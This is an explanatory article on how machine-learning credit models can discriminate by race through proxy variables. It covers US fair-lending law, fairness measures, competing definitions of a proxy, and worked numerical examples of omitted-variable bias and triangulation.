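# Proxy discrimination by race in machine-learning credit models

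## Credit models, protected groups and what counts as a proxy

A credit model is a statistical model that uses what a lender knows about an applicant to predict how likely a loan is to go unpaid. American lenders use such models to decide whom to approve and what interest to charge, and federal law forbids them to consider an applicant's race in these decisions. A lender can easily leave race out of a model, but income, savings, credit history and address all vary, on average, between racial groups. A model that receives only those variables can therefore still give different results to different groups, and some of the variables may give the model information that race would have given it. This last problem is usually called proxy discrimination. Tschantz (2022) observes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that nearly everyone condemns it but people disagree about what it is.

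### Building a credit model

A lender starts with a file of past loans whose outcomes it already knows. Each row describes one borrower at the time of application (number of accounts, share of card limits in use, missed payments, perhaps income) and shows whether that borrower later defaulted. Default is commonly defined as a payment 90 or more days late within a set period, such as 18 or 24 months. An algorithm then finds the pattern that best links the descriptions to the outcomes. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, explains the idea with the example of a spam filter. People label messages as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which features go with the label. In lending, nobody has to add the labels by hand because they come from records of whether borrowers paid.

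The model outputs a probability of default for each new applicant. The lender can reject everyone above a cutoff, say 10%, charge riskier applicants more, or do both.

Most national lenders were using credit scoring by the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The classic tool is the scorecard, a table that awards points for each answer and adds them up. The points usually come from a logistic regression, which gives every variable a weight, sums the weighted variables into a number z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose a lender has estimated

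z = −3 + 2 × (share of card limits in use) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years).

An applicant who uses half of their credit limits and has missed no payments gets z = −2, which is a 12% chance of default. One missed payment raises z to −1.2 and the chance to 23%. If the lender scales its points so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment, one missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 23 points, whatever else is in the file.

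Machine-learning models drop that last restriction. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer, and training adjusts all the weights together. Either kind of model can learn that a missed payment matters much more in a file with two accounts than in one with twenty, without anyone writing that rule. But a variable no longer has a single weight that an analyst can read off. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes a long-running dispute over how to measure a variable's importance in such a model. Some researchers measure how far the output moves when the variable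 changes, while others measure how much the variable improves the model's accuracy.

Analysts often compare models by their AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, so a model whose probabilities are all double what they should be can still have an excellent AUC.

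### The two statutes

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in housing, including by mortgage lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all types of credit and prohibits discrimination against applicants on grounds of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. Traits listed in such laws are called protected characteristics. Under Regulation B, the rules that implement the 1974 act, a creditor "shall not consider race" in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A scoring model may include only one protected characteristic, age, and only if this does not disadvantage applicants aged 62 or older.

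Courts and regulators distinguish two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating similarly situated applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, either openly or through a deliberate stand-in. Disparate impact means applying the same practice to everyone when it disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a sufficient business justification. Kumar and colleagues describe the steps of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy and shows its adverse effect on the group. The lender may answer that the policy meets a legitimate business need. The plaintiff may then reply that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another policy or model that would have served the purpose comparably well with a smaller difference between groups. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act.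 It had not ruled the same way on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act when Kumar and colleagues wrote, though lower courts had upheld the theory since the 1980s. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B, removed disparate impact from the regulation (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

### Lenders who do not know an applicant's race

Regulation B also forbids lenders to ask about race. The main exception is for mortgages. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress passed in response to lenders' refusal to lend in minority neighbourhoods, requires many mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race. A smaller exception allows any lender to ask about race to test its own compliance, provided that applicants know they need not answer. Few lenders use this exception. One suspected reason, reported by Kumar and colleagues, is that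 the data might support a claim against the lender that collected them. In 2003 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules, considered lifting the ban but decided against it, partly because lenders might misuse the information and partly because those who chose to collect it would use inconsistent methods. A third exception is coming for small-business loans, under a data-collection rule that includes race and has a compliance date of January 2028, according to the CFPB.

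For a credit card, a car loan or a personal loan, the lender normally has no record of the applicant's race, and neither do the credit bureaus. When Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study credit scores and race, Federal Reserve staff had to match a sample of 301,536 credit records with demographic data from the Social Security Administration.

Anyone without that kind of access has to estimate an applicant's race. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname with figures on where members of each group live. For each group, it multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's national population that lives in the applicant's local area. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

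If 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, the surname alone gives a 40% probability that the applicant is Black. Suppose the applicant's neighbourhood is also home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so adding the address raises the probability to 1.2 out of 1.8, or 67%. The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. The result, called imputed race, is only a probability for each applicant, and its errors can carry over into any comparison of groups that relies on it. The CFPB has nonetheless used it to gather evidence of disparate impact.

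### Measuring differences between groups

A disparity is a difference between groups in approvals, prices or scores, whatever its cause. An invented example can show the main ways of measuring it. A model sorts 2,000 applicants into two risk levels, and the lender approves everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. For simplicity, assume we later learn how all 2,000 would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
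|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicted risk 5%: applicants (defaults) | 800 (40) | 500 (25) |
| Predicted risk 20%: applicants (defaults) | 200 (40) | 500 (100) |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Average predicted risk of those who repaid | 7.6% | 11.9% |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 50/80, or 0.625. In employment law, a ratio under 0.8 is a common warning sign, a threshold known as the 80% rule. A raw ratio is usually not enough in credit cases, because courts expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants, and the two groups may contain different numbers of them.

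A score is calibrated across groups if it means the same thing in each group. The scores in the table meet this standard. Of the applicants with a predicted risk of 20%, exactly one in five defaults in both group A and group B, and the 5% predictions are also accurate for both. Balance requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in each group, and the scores in the table do not meet this requirement. Applicants who would have repaid had an average predicted risk of 11.9% in group B, against 7.6% in group A. Kumar and colleagues discuss a stricter, related criterion called separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not only the average. The model's AUC over all 2,000 people is 0.69, but this figure does not show how the model performs within either group.

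### Three meanings of "proxy"

Every measure in the table concerns results. An analyst could calculate them all without knowing any of the model's inputs, so they don't show whether any input acts as a substitute for race. Determining this requires a definition of a proxy, and writers on credit use at least three.

The oldest kind of proxy discrimination is intentional. In the middle of the twentieth century, after federal and state laws had barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them declined to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) treats this practice, known as redlining, as the classic case of deliberate proxy discrimination, because the firm chooses which neighbourhoods to exclude based on the race of the people who live there. In law this is disparate treatment,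 which can be proved without statistical evidence.

In a second usage, intent doesn't matter, and a variable is a proxy to the extent that it predicts race. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) call this proxy capacity in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, a paper on European Union law. They define it as the extent to which one could recreate the protected characteristic from the variable. A postcode has high proxy capacity in a segregated city, and a set of variables may have high capacity together even if each reveals little alone. Proxy capacity also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that is uncorrelated with the protected trait across Georgia but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta.

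Whether a variable counts as a proxy also depends on how one measures its link to race. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, points out that a correlation is an average over everybody, so it can be weak even when some values of a variable strongly indicate group membership. For example, a small credit union's members might all belong to one ethnic community. If most people in that community bank elsewhere, the correlation between holding an account there and ethnicity is weak, yet the account identifies the ethnicity of everyone who holds one. Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, therefore tests the value or range of a variable that most strongly indicates group membership. A test that required 95% certainty that someone belongs to a group would almost never flag a proxy for a small group. For a group that makes up half the population, that certainty requires evidence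 19 times as likely among members as among non-members; for a group that makes up 3%, the evidence must be about 614 times as likely. Sharma instead requires the same strength of evidence for every group.

A variable's capacity to act as a proxy for race does no harm by itself, since a lender may hold postcodes on file and give them no weight. Weerts and colleagues therefore speak of proxy discrimination only where there is also proxy use, meaning that the variable affects the prediction.

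The third definition depends on why a variable predicts default. Prince and Schwarcz call a neutral-looking practice proxy discrimination when its usefulness comes at least partly from the fact that it disproportionately harms a protected group. They think machine learning is bound to produce this kind of proxy in certain conditions. Suppose a lender buys data on card purchases. Among 1,000 Black and 1,000 white borrowers, 12% of the Black borrowers and 6% of the white borrowers default, for reasons that the data do not cover, such as whether relatives could help out in a bad month. One shop's customers include 400 of the Black borrowers and 100 of the white borrowers, and within each group customers and non-customers default at the same rate. When the groups are pooled, 10.8% of customers default, compared with 8.4% of everyone else. A race-blind model, one that does not receive race as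 an input, would treat shopping there as a sign of risk, even though it predicts default only because it is a rough indicator of race.

The Federal Reserve's staff turned the same idea into a test. They defined a variable as having a "differential effect" if its weight differs from the weight it would get in a demographically neutral environment, for instance in a model that takes account of race during estimation, or in one estimated on a single racial group. The shop's weight would drop to zero. If a variable's weight dropped from 0.5 to 0.4, the difference of 0.1 would be the proxy effect, the part of the weight that came from the variable's correlation with race. A proxy effect can exist only if race correlates with repayment and the variable correlates with race. The staff called this a statistical relationship, which does not show that race causes default and does not by itself amount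 to disparate impact in law.

A variable can be a proxy under one definition and not under another. If a bank avoids a district in order to avoid Black customers, although people there repay as well as anyone, the district is a deliberate stand-in with high proxy capacity. But it has no proxy effect, because it doesn't help predict repayment. Nobody meant any harm by including the shop, yet its whole weight is proxy effect. Prince and Schwarcz give an example from life insurance, in which an insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes genetic testing for cancer risk among African Americans. Membership indicates race almost completely. Yet it predicts claims because of the members' genes, and would presumably still predict them in a model that controlled for race, so on their definition it is a proxy for genetic risk and not for race.

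Sharma adds that under the Federal Reserve's test, whether a variable has a proxy effect depends on the outcome the model predicts. The same variable could have a proxy effect in a model of credit-card default but not in a model of early mortgage repayment, even though it reveals just as much about race in both.

Whether a model contains a proxy does not determine the size of a disparity. If the two risk levels in the table came entirely from missed payments, and missed payments predicted default equally well within each group, the model would have no proxy effect, but the adverse impact ratio would still be 0.625. Conversely, the shop variable, which is purely a proxy, might move so few applicants across the cutoff that the ratio hardly changed.

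## How race enters a model that is never given it

A variable can have a proxy effect only if it differs between racial groups, and in the United States most of the numbers in a loan application do. The incomes in the table below are Census Bureau figures from Contreras's *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (2026). The figures for net worth (what a family owns minus what it owes) come from the Federal Reserve's *Greater Wealth, Greater Uncertainty* (2023).

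| | Median household income, 2025 | Median family net worth, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | $126,300 | $536,000 |
| White | $91,930 | $285,000 |
| Hispanic | $73,260 | $61,600 |
| Black | $59,980 | $44,900 |

The median Black household has about 65% of the income of the median white household. *Map shows household income for every state* (Marsden, 2026) uses another Census Bureau survey, in which the dollar amounts differ slightly but the ratio is the same.

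The wealth gap is much wider. In 2022 the median white family had a little over six times the net worth of the median Black family. By 2025 the ratio had reached nine to one, and the Black median had fallen by a quarter to $36,800, according to *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), the blog Bureaucracy Times' analysis of the Federal Reserve's latest Survey of Consumer Finances. Sampling error can't explain a gap of nine to one, but it could explain much of the fall in the Black median, since the Federal Reserve put the standard error of the 2022 figure at about $11,000.

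The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7% after inflation but fell among Black and Asian families. Contreras reports that Black household income rose 4.8% in 2025. The two findings are compatible because the Federal Reserve's survey covers income from the year before the interview, so its income data end in 2024.

Money in the bank matters more than total wealth when a car breaks down. In the Federal Reserve's annual survey of household well-being, published in May 2026, the share of Black adults with three months' worth of savings fell more in a year than that of any other group, and the share with $400 for an emergency also fell, as Talking Points Memo's *Black People Worse Off in Trump’s Economy Than Every Other Group* noted. Fewer than half of Black households own their home, compared with roughly three-quarters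 of white households. Renters of all races had a median net worth of $10,600 in 2025.

### From household finances to model inputs

Lenders rarely ask about net worth on a card application, but they record many things that depend on it.

Debt-to-income is the share of a borrower's monthly pre-tax income that goes to debt payments. Payments of $1,500 a month take 20% of the median white household's income and 30% of the median Black household's. The debts are often similar in size. The Census Bureau's *Households With a White, Non-Hispanic Householder Were Ten Times Wealthier Than Those* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between Black and white households in the median amount of medical, student-loan or credit-card debt. But Black households were more likely to have student loans (25.8% versus 17.2%) and medical debt (22.5% versus 13.4%).

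Mortgage lenders also look at the down payment. A 20% down payment on a $400,000 house is $80,000, more than twice the net worth of the median Black family. A buyer who already owns a home can often raise that sum by selling it, and parents who own one can borrow against it to help. A first-time buyer without that help borrows a larger share of the price, which most mortgage models treat as a sign of risk.

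Savings affect card utilisation, the share of card limits in use. A household with savings can pay a $1,200 repair bill without changing its credit file. A household without savings puts the bill on a card, and if its limits total $3,000, its utilisation rises by 40 percentage points. In the small scorecard of the previous section, that adds 0.8 to z, the same as a missed payment.

The length of a credit history depends on when someone first obtained credit. In the same household survey, 54% of Black applicants in 2025 were refused credit or received less than they wanted, more than double the white rate, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed survey reveals cracks beneath stable surface of US financial health*. This comparison doesn't account for income or past repayment, so it can't show whether lenders treated similar applicants differently. But an applicant who is refused, for whatever reason,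 also loses the chance to build a record on that account. Some applicants end up with a thin file, a credit record with too little history to predict repayment well. Renters are at a further disadvantage because landlords seldom report rent to the credit bureaus, while mortgage payments are usually reported.

Then there is the address. Because many American neighbourhoods remain segregated, an address gives information about race along with local house prices and jobs.

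These figures are all medians, and the groups overlap widely. Many Black households earn more than the median white household, so a debt-to-income ratio of 30% is weak evidence of anyone's race. Most inputs have low proxy capacity on their own, but they can still have proxy effects.

### The weight on a permitted variable

Suppose that two things determine an applicant's risk of default: whether they have low savings, and which of two groups they belong to. Then

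risk = a + b × (low savings) + c × (group B).

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The number a is the risk for someone in group A with adequate savings. Low savings add b to the risk in either group. Among people with the same savings, members of group B have an extra risk of c, which may come from any cause the lender has not recorded.

A race-blind model knows the applicant's savings but not the group. The most accurate prediction it can make is the average risk of everyone with the same savings. For applicants with low savings, this is

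a + b + c × (share of low savers who belong to B),

and for everyone else it is

a + c × (share of other applicants who belong to B).

The weight that the model gives to low savings is the difference between these two averages:

weight = b + c × (share of B among low savers − share of B among everyone else).

Savings have a real effect of b. The rest is the proxy effect, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias because it arises when a model omits something that matters for the outcome and is correlated with a variable in the model. The proxy effect disappears if c is zero, meaning that the groups repay equally well once savings are equal, or if group B makes up the same share of low savers as of everyone else. Whether real lending has a proxy effect therefore depends partly on whether income and wealth account for the racial difference in default, which has to be tested with repayment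 data.

A one-variable scorecard from the 1970s would pick up the same bias as a modern algorithm, and so would a loan officer who had learned from experience that people with low savings default more often.

### An example with savings and a postcode

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. A quarter of group A and three-quarters of group B have low savings. Everyone starts with a 4% risk of default, and low savings add 6 percentage points. Members of group B have a risk 4 points higher still for an unrecorded reason, such as having fewer relatives who could help with a payment.

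Of the 1,000 low savers, 750 are in group B, as are 250 of the 1,000 people with adequate savings. The proxy effect is therefore 4 × (75% − 25%), or 2 points, so the model gives low savings a weight of 8 points although their real effect is 6. It predicts 13% for low savers and 5% for everyone else.

Now suppose the lender adds each applicant's postcode, and the groups live entirely apart, so the postcode identifies the group perfectly. Suppose also that where someone lives has no effect of its own on default.

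| | Applicants | True risk | Prediction from savings | Prediction from savings and postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, adequate savings | 750 | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Group A, low savings | 250 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Group B, adequate savings | 250 | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Group B, low savings | 750 | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Average, group A | 1,000 | 5.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Average, group B | 1,000 | 12.5% | 11% | 12.5% |

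When the model uses savings alone, the groups' average predictions differ by 4 points. Adding the postcode widens the gap to 7 points, the true gap in default rates. The weight on low savings falls to 6, its real effect, and the postcode gets a weight of 4, all of it proxy effect. An analyst who examined only the savings variable would find that its proxy effect had gone, even though the model as a whole now relied more heavily on group membership.

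Low savings are 50 percentage points more common in group B, so their real effect accounts for 6 × 50%, or 3 points, of the gap in either model. Adding the postcode raises the proxy effect's contribution from 1 point to 4, but a model with no proxy effect would still have a 3-point gap.

A proxy effect also burdens people outside the group. In the savings-only model, the 250 low savers in group A have a predicted risk 3 points above their true risk, largely because most people with similar savings belong to group B. The 250 members of group B with adequate savings benefit from the opposite error. Adding the postcode removes both errors because it allows the model to distinguish the groups. A lender that chose its model by accuracy alone would therefore keep the postcode.

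The postcode's effect on approvals depends on the cutoff. If the lender approves everyone with a predicted risk under 9%, it approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B with or without the postcode, and the adverse impact ratio stays at 0.33. If the cutoff is 7%, adding the postcode reduces approvals in group B from 25% to zero. At 11%, it raises approvals in group A from 75% to 100% and leaves group B at 25%. An analyst who looked only at approvals at the 9% cutoff would miss the change in the model, although a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would charge most of the applicants a different rate after adding the postcode.

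Proxy effects can also lower a trait's weight. Suppose a trait itself adds 2 points of risk but is three times as common in group A as in group B, with the shares reversed from the savings example. In a model with that trait alone, its weight would be 2 + 4 × (25% − 75%), which is zero. The model would give no weight to a real cause of default because most people who have the trait belong to the group that defaults less for other reasons.

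Richer data strengthens proxying when it reveals more about group membership but leaves out the real cause of the risk. Data on that cause would weaken proxying. Suppose the missing 4 points arise because half of group B lacks help from relatives, nobody in group A does, and lacking it adds 8 points of risk. A model with data on which applicants lack this help would give the postcode no weight. Average predictions for the two groups would still differ by 7 points, but none of that gap would come from proxying. Members of group B who could turn to relatives would no longer be rated riskier because others in the group couldn't.

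### Why deleting the postcode is not enough

The obvious response is to remove the postcode. In the example, this returns the model to its earlier state, and the weight on low savings rises from 6 back to 8. The proxy effect is smaller, and what remains now comes through low savings, which has a real connection with default.

Deleting savings and keeping the postcode is worse. The postcode's weight rises from 4 points to 7 because it now also captures the effect of savings, since low savers are concentrated in group B. The model then predicts a 12.5% risk for every member of group B, including the 250 with adequate savings, whose true risk is 8%. The average gap stays the same. Deleting both variables would close it, but the model would then predict 9% for everyone, which wouldn't help a lender tell applicants apart.

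Real files contain many more variables, and the algebra extends to them easily. Whatever the lender records, the most accurate race-blind prediction in this setting equals

(real effects of the recorded variables) + c × (probability that the applicant is in group B, given those variables).

The model does not have to calculate that probability separately. Training adjusts the weights to predict default, and the result is the same as if someone had estimated each applicant's group from the file and added a charge in proportion. The more accurately the permitted variables jointly identify the group, the more of c the model recovers. Lenders deliberately make a similar estimate when they test for disparities, imputing race from surname and address.

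Many weak clues to a person's race can together be a strong one. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of group B but 40% of group A use a certain kind of shop. Guessing a person's group from this fact alone is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the lender has 25 equally weak clues (phone network, type of employer, hour of application and so on) that are independent of one another within each group, choosing the group that most of them indicate is right about 85% of the time. With 101 clues the figure is 98%, and deleting ten of them lowers it only to 97%. Clues in real data overlap, so each new one adds less than this calculation assumes. The overlap also makes deletion less effective, because the remaining variables contain some of the same information about race as the deleted ones.

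A lender who screened these variables one at a time would probably keep them all, because each has low proxy capacity and would get a weight of only 0.8 points, or 4 × (60% − 40%), in a model that used no other variable. An effect that small is hard to detect in a small dataset. Among the 2,000 applicants in the example, chance alone would typically shift the difference in default rates between people with and without the trait by about 1.3 points, which is larger than the effect itself. With 200,000 loans, the chance variation drops to roughly 0.13 points, and the model can detect the effect reliably. Large lenders have more variables per applicant and more applicants from whom to learn the variables' weights, which helps a model predict default but also helps it recover race.

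### Combinations that a simple scorecard misses

Each variable discussed so far indicates race on its own, so a scorecard that adds up points can use it, but some variables indicate race only in combination.

Suppose a lender operates in two cities of equal size and records which of two phone companies each applicant uses. In the northern city, 80% of Company 1's customers and 20% of Company 2's belong to group B. In the southern city, the percentages are reversed. Overall, half of each company's customers and half of each city's population belong to group B, so neither city nor phone company is correlated with group membership on its own. An ordinary scorecard would therefore give neither variable any weight as a proxy for the group.

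A decision tree can split customers by city and then by phone company. If group B's unexplained extra risk is again 4 points, northern customers of Company 1 default 2.4 points more often than northern customers of Company 2 (4 × (80% − 20%)), and in the south the difference is reversed. Decision trees, boosted-tree models and neural networks can all learn this combination of city and company because it predicts default. Deleting the ten inputs that individually correlate most with race would not remove it.

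Triangulation is a model's recovery of an excluded trait from combinations of permitted variables. It does not necessarily explain every new disparity, because models that can fit combinations can also fit real relationships that a scorecard gets wrong.

### Triangulation and flexibility

Default risk often does not rise in a straight line with credit utilisation. Going from 10% to 20% of a card limit may matter little, while going from 85% to 95% may be a sign that a household is running out of money. A model with one fixed weight for utilisation has to treat both increases the same way. A decision tree can treat them differently, and the resulting improvement in prediction may have nothing to do with race.

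*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) uses two diagrams to distinguish this kind of flexibility from triangulation. Both plot default risk against a permitted characteristic x for a red group and a blue group. The groups have the same average x, but blue borrowers' values are more spread out.

In the flexibility diagram, the true relationship between x and default is the same U-shaped curve for everyone. A straight-line model predicts too little risk at the extremes and too much in the middle. When the lender switches to a model that can fit the curve, predicted risk rises at both ends and falls in between. Blue borrowers lose on average because more of them are at the ends. Their colour has no effect on default once x is known, so inferring it would not improve the new model's predictions.

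In the triangulation diagram, the true relationship between x and risk is a straight line within each group, with blue's line above red's. A straight-line model can't use x to separate the groups, because their average x is the same, so it fits a line between the two. A model that can fit curves predicts higher risk at both extremes of x, where more of the borrowers are blue, producing a U-shape that exists in neither group.

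It can be impossible to tell from a model's predictions which of the two cases applies. Suppose the blue and red groups are the same size, and 80% of blue borrowers and 40% of red borrowers have extreme values of x, split evenly between high and low. Here are default rates that would fit each diagram.

| | Middle values of x | Extreme values of x |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility: red borrowers | 6.5% | 9% |
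| Flexibility: blue borrowers | 6.5% | 9% |
| Triangulation: red borrowers | 5% | 5% |
| Triangulation: blue borrowers | 11% | 11% |
| Race-blind flexible model, either case | 6.5% | 9% |

In both cases, a straight-line model would predict 8% for everybody, while the flexible model would predict 6.5% in the middle and 9% at the extremes, averaging 7.5% for red borrowers and 8.5% for blue. The flexible model's scores match everyone's true risk under flexibility, but under triangulation a red borrower with an extreme x has a 5% risk and a score of 9%.

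An analyst needs repayment records that include race to tell the cases apart. Among red borrowers alone, the difference between middle and extreme values is 2.5 points in the flexibility case and zero in the triangulation case. This comparison applies the logic of the Federal Reserve's test for a differential effect to the shape of a curve as well as the size of a weight.

Under either mechanism, some borrowers gain and others lose. Fuster and colleagues show that when a lender moves to a wider class of models and fits them optimally, the average prediction stays the same while individual predictions spread out. Some borrowers must therefore look riskier than before and others safer, even if the new model never uses race indirectly. Both mechanisms can also operate on the same variable, as when card utilisation has a real curved relationship with default and, at certain values, may also indicate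 group membership. In American mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to flexibility.

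## The case that proxy discrimination cannot be avoided

When a lender deletes a proxy from a credit model, the retrained model can put more weight on other variables that recover part of the lost information. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this makes proxy discrimination by machine-learning systems "virtually inevitable", even when nobody intends it. But their claim depends on a condition that race in lending may not meet.

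### Why a learning system finds substitutes

The claim concerns traits that Prince and Schwarcz call directly predictive. Such a trait helps predict the outcome a firm cares about, and nothing else the firm may use captures the same information more directly. Their clearest example is the gene for Huntington's disease. People with more than a certain number of repeats in the gene will almost certainly develop the disease, people with fewer will not, and no other variable improves on that prediction.

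Suppose the law stops an insurer from using the genetic test. The insurer trains a model on past claims, and training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors. Carriers of the gene claim more, so any variable more common among carriers, such as a parent's illness or visits to a support group's website, will reduce the errors. Because training measures only how well a variable predicts claims, it cannot distinguish a variable that predicts claims in its own right from one that predicts them by revealing the gene.

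Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model can find other proxies even when the law bans the obvious ones. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using genetic test results, family medical history or visits to a genetic counsellor. Prince and Schwarcz accept that such a ban may stop an employer who sets out to identify carriers. But a model without family history still makes errors on carriers, and it can reduce those errors by using membership of a genetics page on social media, or some combination of location, browsing and shopping. They expect the same with race. New York and California have extended their legal definitions of race to cover hair texture and hairstyles, but if race were directly predictive, a model with no data on hairstyles could use purchases of hair products or the programmes that people stream.

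These examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how much of the banned information a model would recover. Prince and Schwarcz expect the replacements to be only slightly less accurate, but the loss of accuracy can be large. In the previous section's savings example, deleting the postcode cut the part of the gap between the groups that was due to proxying from 4 percentage points to 1. But with 101 weak clues to race, deleting ten made almost no difference.

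In the savings example, c is the extra risk in group B among people whose recorded finances are the same. Proxying can add at most c to the difference between the groups' average predictions. If c were 0.2 points, even a model that reconstructed race perfectly would widen the gap by only 0.2 points.

The condition also determines what counts as a proxy for race. In their life-insurance example, Prince and Schwarcz treat membership of a Facebook group about genetic testing for African Americans as a proxy for genes and not for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black. This depends on their stated assumption that variables such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. If these variables left part of that difference unexplained, a model without race would give membership extra weight for that part, and membership would be a proxy for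 both genes and race.

### Whether race in credit meets the condition

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three kinds of proxy discrimination by why the forbidden trait predicts the outcome. It is "causal" when the trait itself produces the outcome, as the Huntington's gene does. It is "opaque" when the trait stands for a cause that nobody can yet measure well. For example, young women have fewer car accidents than young men partly because they drive more carefully, but most insurers have had little data on how carefully people drive. It is "indirect" when the trait stands for something that the firm could measure but hasn't. If an employer needs tall staff but has no record of applicants' heights, its model might use viewing habits to predict sex, and sex to predict height.

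On this account, only causal and opaque proxying are inevitable. The employer can end indirect proxying by recording heights. But opaque proxying can also end if a better measurement becomes available, as it has for some car insurers that now record sudden braking.

In lending, if a racial difference in default remained after the lender had accounted for everything in its files, the proxying could be indirect, opaque or causal. If the difference came from relatives helping with payments, the proxying would be indirect if lenders could get reliable information about that help, and opaque if they couldn't. It could be causal if, for instance, employers laid off Black workers first in a downturn and those workers then missed payments.

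Prince and Schwarcz concede that race fits their condition less intuitively than genes or disability do. They think it often fits anyway because race is correlated with education, imprisonment and income for reasons that are not always measurable. They mention lending only in passing and offer no repayment data. They therefore establish what a model would do if race helped predict default even after accounting for the data the lender records, but not that race does so. Race could add information for one lender but not another, because a bank that sees every transaction in a current account may already measure something that a card issuer with only a credit report misses.

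### How past disadvantage enters the data

A wider argument for inevitability holds that a model trained on data from an unequal society will reproduce the inequality, whether or not any variable stands in for race. Barocas and Selbst gave the best-known version in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which goes through the steps of building a model and shows how disadvantage can enter at each one.

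Whoever builds a credit model must choose the outcome it predicts, the past examples it learns from and the variables it uses. A model that predicts any late payment will rank people differently from one that predicts total losses. If the examples are loan officers' decisions, the model learns the officers' prejudices along with their judgement. Repayment records avoid that problem but cover only people who received loans. Variables that are cheap to collect may describe some groups poorly.

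Barocas and Selbst argue that even if a lender does all this well, the criteria that correctly sort people by merit may also sort them by group, because past disadvantage has left the groups with different levels of what the criteria measure. Prince and Schwarcz object that this account conflates ordinary disparities with proxy effects. The point about merit concerns variables that predict the outcome by themselves and also differ by race, so it describes a disparity without any proxy effect.

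Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, distinguishes inputs that accurately measure an unfair world from inputs that measure it badly. If employers discriminate against a worker, the worker's lower income is real and makes a loan harder to repay. But a credit score that counts mortgage payments and ignores rent understates the reliability of a tenant who has never paid late. Inputs can also contain plain errors. In a Federal Trade Commission study that Gillis cites, 21% of consumers had a confirmed mistake in at least one of their three credit reports.

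More data can correct a bad measurement, but a more precise record of income just reflects the effects of an unfair labour market more accurately. Many inputs are both badly measured and shaped by unfair conditions. Gillis points to the online lender LendingClub, whose own risk grades became less correlated with standard credit scores as it used more kinds of data. This is consistent with the idea that new data can reduce reliance on a flawed score, but it doesn't show that racial gaps narrowed.

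Decisions based on these inputs can also affect later data. Prince and Schwarcz describe a loop in which an applicant rejected by a hiring model has less steady work, then less access to credit, then trouble paying for insurance and healthcare. Each setback becomes an accurate predictor for the next firm's model.

### Controlling inputs and controlling outcomes

In 2019 a man complained that his new Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis cites this reply as an example of what she calls the input fallacy, the belief that a lender can guarantee fair results by controlling what goes into a model. She finds the same belief in rules that exclude protected characteristics, rules that also exclude their proxies, and rules that restrict models to approved variables.

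To test it, she built a hypothetical lender from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston dataset of real mortgage applications. The dataset doesn't show who later defaulted, so she simulated defaults by fitting a model to lenders' rejection decisions and scaling its results to match published default rates. She then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants with more than 40 variables each, and applied it to another 2,000. The random forest was not given race, but it predicted lower risks for white applicants than for minority applicants.

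That gap is weak evidence about real repayment, because the simulated defaults come from lenders' decisions and may carry over any bias in them. Another of Gillis's results avoids this problem because it doesn't use defaults. She predicted applicants' race more accurately from the ordinary mortgage variables than from their zip codes, so a regulator who banned zip codes would still leave lenders with the better predictor of race.

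This finding shows that a model could reconstruct race from ordinary mortgage data. Doing so would improve its predictions only if race helps to predict default, which is Prince and Schwarcz's condition.

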